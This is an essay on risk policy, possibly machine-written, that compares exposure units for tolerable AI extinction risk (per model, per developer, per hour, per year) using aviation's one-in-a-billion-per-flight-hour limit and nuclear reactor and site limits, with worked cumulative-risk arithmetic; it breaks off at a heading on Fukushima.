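# Per model, per developer, per hour or per lifetime: how the choice of unit changes the tolerable probability of AI extinction

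## Exposure units, denominators and risk budgets

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a society, a regulator or a company is willing to accept. Many fields express theirs as numbers. Aviation has a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, nuclear power has limits per reactor-year, and other fields set limits per rocket launch or per human lifetime. People who ask how much risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would be tolerable often borrow one of these numbers. Each combines a probability with an exposure unit, or denominator, which is whatever comes after the word "per". The unit is harder to copy than the probability because AI has no settled counterpart to a flight hour or a reactor-year. A limit could apply per model, per developer, per year or per hour of operation, and the total risk it permits differs enormously depending on the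 unit.

### Per what?

Whether American coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on the denominator. In *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, Laird discusses an example from the risk analysts Crouch and Wilson, in which deaths per million tons of coal fell from 1.15 to 0.42 over that period while deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 to 1.81. New machinery let the mines produce somewhat more coal with 144,000 daily workers instead of 483,000, so fewer miners died per ton, but each remaining miner ran a greater risk. Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton the more appropriate measure from a national point of view, and deaths per worker perhaps more relevant to a labor leader. Laird objects that this makes the distribution of risk look like a special interest, and argues that no scientific criterion can settle which measure to use.

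Changing the unit is often harmless. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety thresholds, lists a US target for bridges equivalent to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over the bridge's lifetime, or about 1 in 320,000 per year. These are the same limit because a typical bridge serves for 75 years, and multiplying the yearly figure by 75 gives the lifetime one. The conversion works because engineers broadly agree on how long a bridge stands. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the general rule that a shorter period requires a stricter limit because it accounts for a smaller share of the overall risk.

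A limit is a decision about how much risk to tolerate, while an estimate is someone's view of how large the risk is. In the usual procedure, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a company compares its estimate with the limit, adds safety measures if the estimate is too high, and then estimates again. For AI, the estimate is the weaker part of this procedure because there is little accident data and analysts have to rely on models and expert judgment.

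People also sometimes mistake a bound for an estimate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines arguments that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Some of these arguments relied on the survival of the Moon and the stars to set an upper bound on the probability of disaster. Such a bound means only that a larger risk would have left traces that astronomers do not see. The true risk could be far smaller, or zero.

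### Adding up many exposures

Suppose that one exposure, such as the release of one model, has a probability p of causing the harm. It passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, n of them all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative probability, meaning the probability that the harm happens at least once, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

According to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but a house on the flood plain has a 26% chance of at least one such flood over a 30-year mortgage.

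Some exposures are continuous, and then there is no n to count. The quantity to use is the hazard rate λ, the probability of the harm per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Cut a period of length T into n thin slices, each with a probability of λT/n. The chance of getting through all the slices is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get thinner. For a constant hazard rate the cumulative probability is

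1 − exp(−λT)

When the total is small, adding the probabilities for each exposure gives nearly the same answer. For two exposures the exact total is 2p − p². If p is one in a million, the correction p² is one in a trillion. The simple sum np overshoots by at most half its own square. A sum of 1% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.995%, and a sum of 10% to about 9.5%. Addition becomes inaccurate for larger sums, and a sum of 100% corresponds to a true probability of about 63%.

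Kent's collider case contains a slip of this kind. Dar and colleagues derived a bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that a planned ten-year run of the collider would quickly destroy the Earth, and inferred that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times the bound is 1. Kent points out that the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point during that time. If the runs are independent and the risk of each is exactly at the bound, the formula gives a probability of 63%.

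A tiny cumulative chance of survival can mislead in the opposite direction, because even that may require a very low risk in each period. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) calculates that for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction per century would have to be around two in a million or lower. Many writers estimate 15 to 20% for this century. Thorstad prefers to work with risk per period, partly because people alive today have some control over nearby centuries and very little over distant ones. Regulators are in a similar position, since they can enforce this year's limit but survival depends on the risk across all years.

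Both formulas rest on assumptions. The first assumes that exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the others. This fails if, for instance, many models share a flaw. Whatever the correlation, the total probability cannot exceed the sum np. Independence is unnecessary if p is defined as the probability of extinction from each exposure given that all the earlier ones passed safely, because the survival probabilities then multiply exactly.

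The other assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant. USGS warns that what was once a 100-year flood may not be one today, since new buildings, reservoirs and shifts in climate all alter the yearly chance. When the hazard rate changes, the area under its curve replaces λT, and the total depends heavily on the path the rate takes. A yearly chance that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to less than 2%, however long one waits, while doubling it every year instead brings the cumulative probability past 50% in the sixth year. A constant rate is easier to assume for limits than for estimates, because a regulator can set the same limit for every year. The formulas then give the total risk if every exposure sits exactly at its limit, though real systems may be much safer.

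### Why extinction is a special case

Most regulated harms can recur. If a fleet of aircraft has an expected 3.5 crashes in 20 years, investigators can study the first crash and the regulator can tighten the rules before the second. Human extinction can happen only once, so an "expected 3.5 extinctions" can only mean that extinction is very likely. There are no earlier cases to check an estimate against, and nobody would be left to correct the limit afterwards.

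Extinction also kills everyone, which removes a distinction that ordinary safety rules depend on. Regulators often set an individual limit, on the risk that a given person dies, and a separate societal limit, on single events that kill groups of people. If a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a fatal explosion, a particular neighbor's annual chance of dying in one may be only 1 in a million, because most such explosions would kill somebody else. But if the probability of extinction is P, every living person's probability of dying from it is also P.

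Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators use an individual risk limit of one in a million per year. Because extinction would kill everyone, applying that limit to AI extinction also sets a societal limit of one in a million per year for an event with some eight billion deaths. A survey they cite found that societal limits for events with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The borrowed limit therefore matches the laxest of these, even though extinction would kill millions of times more people.

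Kent compares extinction risks by their expected deaths, which he calculates by multiplying the probability by the population. The collider bound of 2 in 100 million, which Dar and colleagues had called safe and stringent, allowed up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction today comes to roughly 8,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would otherwise have been born later.

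The equality also makes it easy to turn a figure for humanity into a personal one. According to BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, a 2016 report by two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute, used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year to calculate an individual's chance of dying in an extinction event. Over 80 years, that chance is about 7.7%. The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which used it as a modeling assumption, not as an estimate of the risk or a limit on it.

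### The reference scenario

To compare units, we have to apply them to the same amount of AI, so the reference scenario is a hypothetical industry of fixed size. Five developers each release four new models a year, and each model stays in service for one year with 100,000 copies running. This continues for 20 years. The figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

The scenario contains 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 models, 100 developer-years and 20 world-years. A world-year is one year of the whole world living with the industry. A model-hour is one hour of one model in service, however many copies run. At 8,760 hours each, the 400 models total about 3.5 million model-hours. A copy-hour is one hour of a single running copy, and the scenario contains about 350 billion of them.

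Now take a limit of one in a million on the probability of extinction, and change nothing but the unit.

| The limit of one in a million applies to | Number in the scenario | Total risk permitted over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| the whole 20-year period | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| each world-year | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| each developer-year | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| each model | 400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| each model-hour | about 3.5 million | about 97% |
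| each copy-hour | about 350 billion | practically 100% |

Simple addition is enough for the first four rows. In the fifth, λT is about 3.5, so the total risk is 1 − exp(−3.5), or about 97%. This is the risk an industry could run while still complying with the rule, not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. To hold the 20-year total to one in a million, the regulator would have to set the limit per model-hour at about 1 in 3.5 trillion.

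The choice of row depends partly on where the danger comes from, not on arithmetic alone. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state and step risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there, like the risk of an asteroid impact. A step risk comes from a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. A limit per model fits better than a limit per hour if the danger comes mainly from introducing a new and more capable model, while a limit per year or per hour fits better if it comes from having such systems around at all. *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but that label does not settle what to count, because the step may be humanity's whole passage to advanced AI, which could include one release or several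 hundred.

### Shared and separate budgets

Suppose two developers, A and B, face a limit of one in a million per year. With separate budgets, each may run a risk of one in a million, so the permitted total is about two in a million. A third developer would raise it to about three in a million. With a shared budget, the risks from A and B together must stay within one in a million. They might take half each, or A might take 0.8 in a million and leave B with 0.2. Dividing a total limit in this way is called apportionment. A third developer would leave the permitted total unchanged, but if A and B had already used up the budget, one of them would have to give up part of its share.

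In the table, the limits for the whole period and for each world-year are shared budgets, because everyone's risk counts against the same number. The limits per developer-year, model, model-hour and copy-hour are separate budgets, so the total risk they permit grows with the industry.

A budget can also cover several kinds of accident within one activity. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues recount that a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined later replaced them. This raised the permitted total only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two hazards would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

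AI developers mostly work with neither kind of budget. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the industry's criteria for acceptable risk are usually capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. These thresholds do not express risk as a likelihood and severity of harm, so they cannot be added into a total. Many developers also look at marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when baselines shift, absolute risk can rise across the industry undetected. In the reference scenario, 400 models that each add one in 10,000 to the probability of extinction would bring the total to about 4%, while every developer could truthfully describe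 the increase from its latest model as negligible.

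## Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

Several works on AI risk cite aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues quote it as an example of a risk threshold, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists it alongside limits for bridges, dams and nuclear plants. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, present it as the kind of measurable standard that AI regulation lacks. The limit comes from safety rules for onboard systems in large airliners, such as flight controls and electrical power. Regulators apply it separately to each way those systems could fail catastrophically, and a single aircraft can have many.

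### Where the number comes from

British regulators began working toward the figure in the 1960s, while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. The derivation appears in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024), the system safety guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives to manufacturers.

The British started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, and concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. This was a shared budget for every catastrophic system failure on the aircraft. Checking it meant analyzing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft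 has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1 million) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults produces it. The FAA classes it as catastrophic if it would kill several people (two or more, in a safety assessment), usually with the loss of the aircraft.

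The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a European body that preceded the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), followed the same steps. JAA's *System Design and Analysis* describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption, which regulators needed because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the overall target until engineers have analyzed all its systems together. EASA's guidance has the same limit, according to a summary by the training company Sofema (2024).

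Sources disagree about the starting point, though the final number is the same either way. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the worldwide rate in the 1970s was about four accidents per million hours, and systems caused about a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours. By those figures, a target of one per ten million required a fourfold improvement. The FAA and JAA documents both start from one accident per million hours, so the target only held new designs to the safety level already achieved.

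The division by 100 matters more to anyone applying the number elsewhere. An aircraft with all 100 conditions at the limit would average one catastrophic system failure per ten million flight hours, and accidents from other causes would add to that. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could comply on every one and still have three times the failure rate originally budgeted. The FAA warns in its circular that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed using them alongside other methods have proved acceptably safe in service.

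### What the number does not cover

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours. Engineers reach such low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. If two components each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and only losing both is catastrophic, the chance that both fail within the same hour is about one in a billion.

This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and a single failure must not lead to catastrophe, whatever its probability. The rule leaves certain hazards, such as jammed flight controls and bursting engine rotors, to other regulations. Manufacturers also need not assume that a single failure coincides with extremely rare environmental or operating conditions. They may disregard a failure that any experienced person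 would agree simply could not happen, but they may not use probabilities to argue for this. According to the JAA, even extensive service experience without a particular failure is never enough to show that it could not happen.

The JAA also did not apply these probability methods directly to software, because it considered it infeasible to assess the number or kind of errors left in a finished program. Instead, regulators control how companies develop and check the software. The FAA similarly uses its numbers only for "statistically controllable" hazards, and for complex systems it relies on disciplined development to catch design mistakes. It also exempts some hazards because nobody can calculate their probability. For certain evacuation equipment, for example, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

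The one-in-a-billion figure therefore fits AI less well than its precision suggests. A dangerous tendency that a model acquires in training is closer to a design error than to a worn-out part. If every copy of the model shares it, the copies do not back each other up, and in the FAA's terms their failures count as a single failure. A regulator who borrowed the whole aviation approach would start with the ban on catastrophic single failures and apply one in a billion only to the remaining risk.

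### The same rule over the life of a fleet

The rule explained in the FAA circular *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA defines this as "not anticipated to occur" over the combined service lives of every aircraft of the same type, so the rule's unit of exposure is the service life of a whole fleet. One in a billion per flight hour is guidance on how to show numerically that a failure condition meets this standard, and the binding rule contains no hourly figure for catastrophic failures.

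The FAA defines the hourly figure as a fleet average. Engineers predict how many times the failure condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

The two versions of the rule agree well for a small fleet. Suppose each aircraft flies 100,000 hours before it retires, a round number for illustration. A fleet of 100 aircraft then flies ten million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the hourly limit has a 1% chance of ever occurring. A fleet of 4,800 flies 480 million hours, and the chance rises to 38%. It would be odd to say that nobody anticipates an event with a 38% chance. For the FAA, meeting the hourly limit is not sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen. But because component data are imprecise, the FAA may also accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit,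 which would mean a 76% chance in the larger fleet.

The FAA says it aims to prevent such failures on every large airliner the rule covers. However, it certifies one type at a time, so in practice each type has its own risk budget.

The FAA applies the limit per flight rather than per hour to failures that are dangerous only during one phase of a flight, such as landing. It divides the probability for the flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. If engineers instead averaged the danger over the whole flight, the landing on a ten-hour flight could carry ten times as much risk as on a one-hour flight and still meet the limit.

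### What changed in 2024

The 2024 revision did not change the limit of one in a billion. It replaced the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the circular that Koessler and colleagues cite for the limit. It also put definitions of the probability terms into the regulation, added a "hazardous" category just below "catastrophic", and wrote the ban on catastrophic single failures into the main system safety rule. The 1988 circular had already ruled out, in general, treating a single failure as extremely improbable. Much of the revision brought US rules into line with EASA's, which had included similar provisions on hidden failures since 2020.

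Hidden failures were the main safety concern. Suppose a backup component has failed unnoticed on one flight in a million, and the main component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing per hour. The average risk across all flights is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit, but passengers on the affected flight face a risk of 1 in 1,000 per hour. According to the FAA, its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe.

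Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden, unless the system would meet the main limits even with the failure present. A stricter test applies when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that further protection is impractical and that the combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000. It must also show that, with a hidden failure present, the remaining risk is "remote", defined in the circular as about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The example above would fail this last requirement by a factor of 100.

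The revision protects passengers who would otherwise bear far more than the average risk. With extinction risk, everyone is exposed to every model, so nobody bears more than the average. If 400 models have an average risk of one in a million, the total is nearly the same whether each model has that risk or one model has a risk of 1 in 2,500 and the rest have none. A separate cap on the worst model would still be useful, because the developer and the regulator could stop that model without stopping the others.

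### Fifteen more crashes

After a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated how many more would crash if Boeing left the aircraft's automated flight control system, MCAS, unchanged. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) dates the analysis to December 3, 2018, and gives the result as at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Other outlets reported "up to" or "as many as" 15. According to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the FAA's projection covered 45 years, and the agency assumed that the fleet would eventually grow to 4,800.

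The FAA had issued a safety directive in November but did not ground the aircraft. About three months after the analysis, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that released the analysis, accused the agency of having "rolled the dice" with public safety.

If the 4,800 aircraft fly 480 million hours between them, as in the illustration above, the projected 15 crashes amount to one per 32 million flight hours. A passenger on a two-hour flight would have a 1 in 16 million chance of being in such a crash. Few people would cancel a trip over that risk, but the rate is about 31 times the limit for a single failure condition. It is also almost a third of the rate that the British regulators had intended to allow for all the systems on an aircraft combined.

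Over 480 million flight hours, one failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per hour would cause an expected 0.48 crashes, and 100 such conditions would cause an expected 48. Real fleets can be much safer, since many failure conditions occur at rates well below the limit.

The projection also depended on how quickly pilots would react. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would be able to follow its directive and react within 10 seconds. If the number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail to react in time, a success rate of 95 out of 100 would turn 15 crashes into 75. In its 2024 circular, which covers the certification of new designs and not fleets in service, the FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

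*FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, ProgramBusiness' repost of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the MAX had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights when regulators grounded it after two years in service. The previous 737 model had one fatal crash per ten million flights. The MAX's rate was about 32 times the projected average for a two-hour flight, though two crashes are too few to establish a rate with any confidence.

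### One event per 114,155 plane-years

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) restates the aviation limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours as one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. This figure is one billion divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

A plane-year in this sense is a year of nonstop flight. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would need about 333,000 calendar years to reach a billion hours. Converting the limit to plane-years therefore makes it sound looser than it is for one aircraft and one failure condition.

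Two other omissions have larger effects in the opposite direction. First, Campos and colleagues leave out the division by 100. They present the limit as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but it applies to each failure condition that could cause one. With 100 conditions, the interval for a single aircraft shrinks from 114,155 to about 1,142 years of nonstop flight. Second, they leave out the size of the fleet. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 14.4 million hours annually and reaches a billion in 69 years. If each aircraft has 100 conditions at the limit, the fleet would have a catastrophic system failure about every eight months.

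The figure of 114,155 years applies to a single aircraft flying continuously. That is longer than recorded history, so the event would practically never happen to any one aircraft, but the world has many aircraft, and the event should be expected sooner somewhere among them.

### Which hours does an AI system accumulate?

A flight hour is one hour in the air for one aircraft, regardless of how many passengers are on board, so two aircraft flying for the same hour count as two flight hours. AI has at least three possible equivalents, which are the calendar hour, the model-hour and the copy-hour. In the reference scenario, each calendar hour contains 20 model-hours and two million copy-hours. The table applies a limit of one in a billion per hour to all three units, first to extinction overall and then separately to each of 100 ways AI might cause it.

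| Hours counted | Number over 20 years | Total risk with one limit | Total risk with 100 failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| calendar hours | 175,200 | about 1 in 5,700 | about 1.7% |
| model-hours | about 3.5 million | about 0.35% | about 30% |
| copy-hours | about 350 billion | practically 100% | practically 100% |

All of these readings use the same limit of one in a billion. If a regulator also adopted the FAA's allowance of up to three times the limit, the 30% would become about 65%. A limit per copy-hour would have to be one in two quadrillion to be as strict as one in a billion per calendar hour.

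A running copy of a model is the most obvious counterpart to an aircraft, but whether copy-hours are the right unit depends on how the danger arises. All 737 MAX aircraft had the same flaw in their flight control system. Each crash also required a faulty sensor reading on a particular flight, so the risk grew with the number of hours flown. Copy-hours suit an AI danger of this kind, in which a rare situation leads one copy to take a catastrophic action. If the danger instead lies in the model's goals, all the copies would act on them at the same opportunity. Running 100,000 copies would then not create 100,000 separate risks, so model-hours or a limit per model would fit better.

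The fleet-life version of the aviation rule also points toward a limit per model. If a model corresponds to an aircraft type, the rule would be that extinction must not be anticipated during the service life of all its copies. The permitted risk would then no longer grow with the number of copies. But "not anticipated" is too vague for this purpose. If a regulator took it to mean a chance of 1% or less per model, 400 models could together carry a 98% probability of extinction.

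Hours are much easier to count for some AI systems, such as automated cars. ISO 26262, a standard for electronics in road vehicles that *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* also lists, sets a target of one random hardware failure per 100 million hours for equipment as critical as the brakes on all four wheels. The hours are counted for each vehicle separately, so ten million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have about 37 such failures a year at the target rate. The same unit works for an automated car, because it is one machine on one road and its crash kills the people nearby. A language model that serves millions of users at once has no equivalent of the single vehicle.

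Tests of AI systems may not measure anything per hour. Levy and Perl give the aviation limit as one in a billion "per working hour" for a safety-critical function such as flight control. RoMA, the statistical tool they propose for AI, estimates how likely a neural network is to misclassify an input after a small random change to it, which is a probability per input. To compare that with an hourly limit, an engineer has to know how many inputs the system handles in an hour. A braking system that analyzes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If a single error could be catastrophic and the errors were independent, a limit of one in a billion per hour would become one in 36 trillion per image. Levy and Perl limit RoMA to a model's internal errors, so it does not cover deliberate attacks, just as aviation's probabilities do not cover sabotage.

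Aviation's limit also depends on the severity of the accident. The FAA's permitted probability falls from about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for major failure conditions to one in ten million for hazardous ones and one in a billion for catastrophic ones. The scale stops at the loss of an aircraft, but one simple way to extend it is to keep the expected number of deaths constant. Extinction would kill about 40 million times as many people as the crash of an airliner with 200 on board, so the limit would fall to about one in 40 quadrillion per hour. Even if a regulator then counted copy-hours, the total permitted probability in the reference scenario would be about nine in a million over 20 years, so adjusting for severity would more than offset the least favorable choice of hours.

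The first step of the British derivation is the hardest to repeat for AI. The regulators had a record of severe accidents, and they judged that new aircraft should not be more dangerous than the ones people already flew in. AI has caused no extinctions from which to calculate a starting rate, and the public has never knowingly accepted any level of extinction risk from it.

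## Nuclear power: limits per reactor and per site

Nuclear regulators state their limits per year, so they avoid aviation's problem of deciding which hours to count. They still have to decide what each limit applies to. Some limits restrict how often an event, such as core damage, may happen at one reactor. Others restrict the risk to a person who lives nearby, and that person may live near several reactors.

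### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. Two of them are numerical. According to NRC staff's summary, an average neighbor's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the local population's risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had wanted limits of 1%. The goals were not a regulation, but they influenced later decisions, including how the NRC judges whether to require changes at existing plants.

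Both goals limit the risk to an individual. Wallis (2005), writing for the NRC's expert advisory committee in *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing*, puts the American background at about 100,000 accidental deaths and 500,000 cancer deaths a year. In a population of 300 million, the goals come to about 1 in 3 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 600,000 for cancer. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, people still cite absolute figures that analysts calculated from American death rates in the 1980s. Those fixed figures do not tighten as everyday life becomes safer, although a goal defined as a share of background risk should.

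The goals also don't depend on how many people live near a plant. Some committee members therefore wanted a separate limit on total deaths and contaminated land, while others thought the rules on where companies may build already dealt with this. Wallis cites an estimate that all American plants together would cause about one early death and 90 later deaths a year.

Checking whether a plant meets the goals requires assumptions about weather, population and evacuation. Engineers therefore often use two substitutes that describe mainly the reactor. These are the frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, and the frequency of a large release of radioactive material into the surroundings. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the American figures as 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 per year for a large release. Both apply to each reactor and count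 events. The second can be ten times stricter because a containment building should keep most core damage accidents from becoming large releases.

The release figure matches the goal for prompt deaths if a large release has about a 1 in 30 chance of killing a given neighbor. Dana Powers and John Sieber, two members who dissented from the committee's letter, knew of no defensible analysis showing which release figure would match the goal. Extinction would require no such analysis, because it kills everyone, so the limit on its probability is also the limit on each person's risk of dying from it.

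### The British bands

The British limits go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, whose chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) set out those guidelines, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now applies the resulting framework. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

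These bands limit the risk to an individual. Koessler and colleagues restate them as limits "per plant-year", but ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) applies them to a neighbor's total accident risk from all the facilities on a site. If each of ten facilities had its own limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, someone living beside them could face a total risk of 1 in 1,000 per year.

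ONR also has stricter limits for single facilities. A facility that only just met them would expose a neighbor to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the limit for the whole site. Operators often give each facility a quota of risk, and the quotas together must not exceed the site limit. In practice the facility limits are used more than the site limit, because few changes to one facility noticeably alter the total. ONR expects a new calculation for the whole site if the risk from one facility rises significantly or the operator adds a major new facility.

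By law, a member of the public may receive at most one millisievert of radiation a year from nuclear sites in normal operation, however many companies run them. Sites that are close together therefore each need a lower limit, and official guidance recommends less than 0.3 millisieverts a year per source. ONR interprets a source as one site under one operator's control. Three neighboring operators at 0.3 millisieverts each would together stay below the legal limit, but four would exceed it.

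In one case ONR relaxed a limit by changing only its unit. It originally intended certain limits on accidents affecting workers to apply to all accidents at a facility combined. It then decided that this was too strict, almost ten times as demanding as its other guidance, and applied the same numbers to each accident separately. The British aviation regulators, by contrast, had divided their total by 100 when they made a similar change.

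ONR sets two limits on how often accidents that kill 100 people or more may happen at each site. The upper one is 1 in 100,000 per year and the lower one is 1 in 10 million per year. The death toll includes cancer deaths over the following 100 years, but only those in the UK.

None of these numbers is a strict cutoff. ONR tells inspectors not to argue over small revisions to an estimate, because moving it across the cutoff does not make an unsafe plant safe. ONR's draft revision, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), would let an older plant above the upper limit keep running if no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce the risk. The draft keeps both bands but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not ask for improvements.

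ONR planned to publish the final text by the end of the year and to update the risk framework after hearing from a government panel (ONR, 2026). The government announced the panel in March to review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability of risk (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026).

### Adding up the fleet

The United States has about 95 power reactors and the world about 440. If each had a core damage risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, such an accident would happen on average about every 105 years in the United States and every 23 years worldwide. The chance of at least one within 20 years would be about 17% in the United States and 59% worldwide. If each reactor's risk of a large release were 1 in 100,000 per year, one would happen on average about every 230 years worldwide.

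The world's reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so if core damage had occurred at exactly the limiting rate, we would expect about two damaged cores by now. The three best-known accidents damaged five cores, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The cores of a few smaller or experimental reactors also partly melted.

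How bad this record looks depends on whether we count damaged cores or accidents. If the five cores had failed independently, a fleet at the limit would have had about a 5% chance of five or more failures. But the three at Fukushima failed together, and the chance of three or more separate accidents is about 32%. The record is worse for large releases, with two (Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 20,000 reactor-years, ten times the American limit. But all the reactors involved predate the 1986 goals, and a Soviet design is poor evidence about American ones. The American fleet has had one major core damage accident and no large release in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is too little experience to show whether it meets either limit.

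No limit described so far covers a country's total or the world's. Doubling the number of reactors could double the number of accidents even if every reactor met its limit. Regulators can compensate by tightening the limits for new designs. Most members of the NRC's advisory committee leaned toward tightening them to 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release, but wanted to study the consequences before recommending this.

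### One limit for the site or one for each reactor

A neighbor of three reactors, each at its limit, bears three times the risk that the limit allows for one reactor. For a long time the NRC did not add up the risks from reactors at the same site. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011), written from a practicing risk analyst's viewpoint, considers this justified for existing sites but notes that NRC staff expected modular plants to have significantly more than three reactors. In 2003, according to the NRC, the commissioners asked their staff for options for making modular designs account for the combined risk of their reactors.

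In 2005 the staff proposed that the combined risk from all new reactors on a site should meet the safety goals. Existing reactors would not count, even if they already exceeded the goals by themselves. The advisory committee objected that the risk to people living nearby comes from every reactor on the site.

The committee was divided over modular plants such as the pebble bed modular reactor, a small design that the developer proposed to build in packages of eight. Some members wanted the whole package to meet a single core damage limit, for instance 1 in 100,000 per year, which would give each module a limit of 1 in 800,000 if they shared it equally. Others wanted to apply the 1 in 100,000 limit to each module, which would allow the package about 1 in 12,500.

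The members who favored a shared limit argued that the number of new reactors on a site could vary tenfold, and that the public should get the same protection from eight small ones as from one large one. They also doubted that anyone could meaningfully analyze a single module, because the modules might interact.

Supporters of separate limits replied that core damage frequency measures how well a design keeps radioactive material inside the fuel, which does not depend on how many copies the company builds. A small module also holds less material, and a designer might make it so small that its worst accident could not produce what regulators count as a large release unless several modules failed together.

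The argument from size works for reactors. Eight modules that each hold an eighth of the material could together have eight times as many accidents as one large reactor and still release the same amount on average. The argument fails for extinction, because extinction would be just as bad if a small developer's model caused it. Splitting one large AI developer into eight smaller ones, each with the original limit, would therefore allow eight times the risk of extinction.

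### Fukushima

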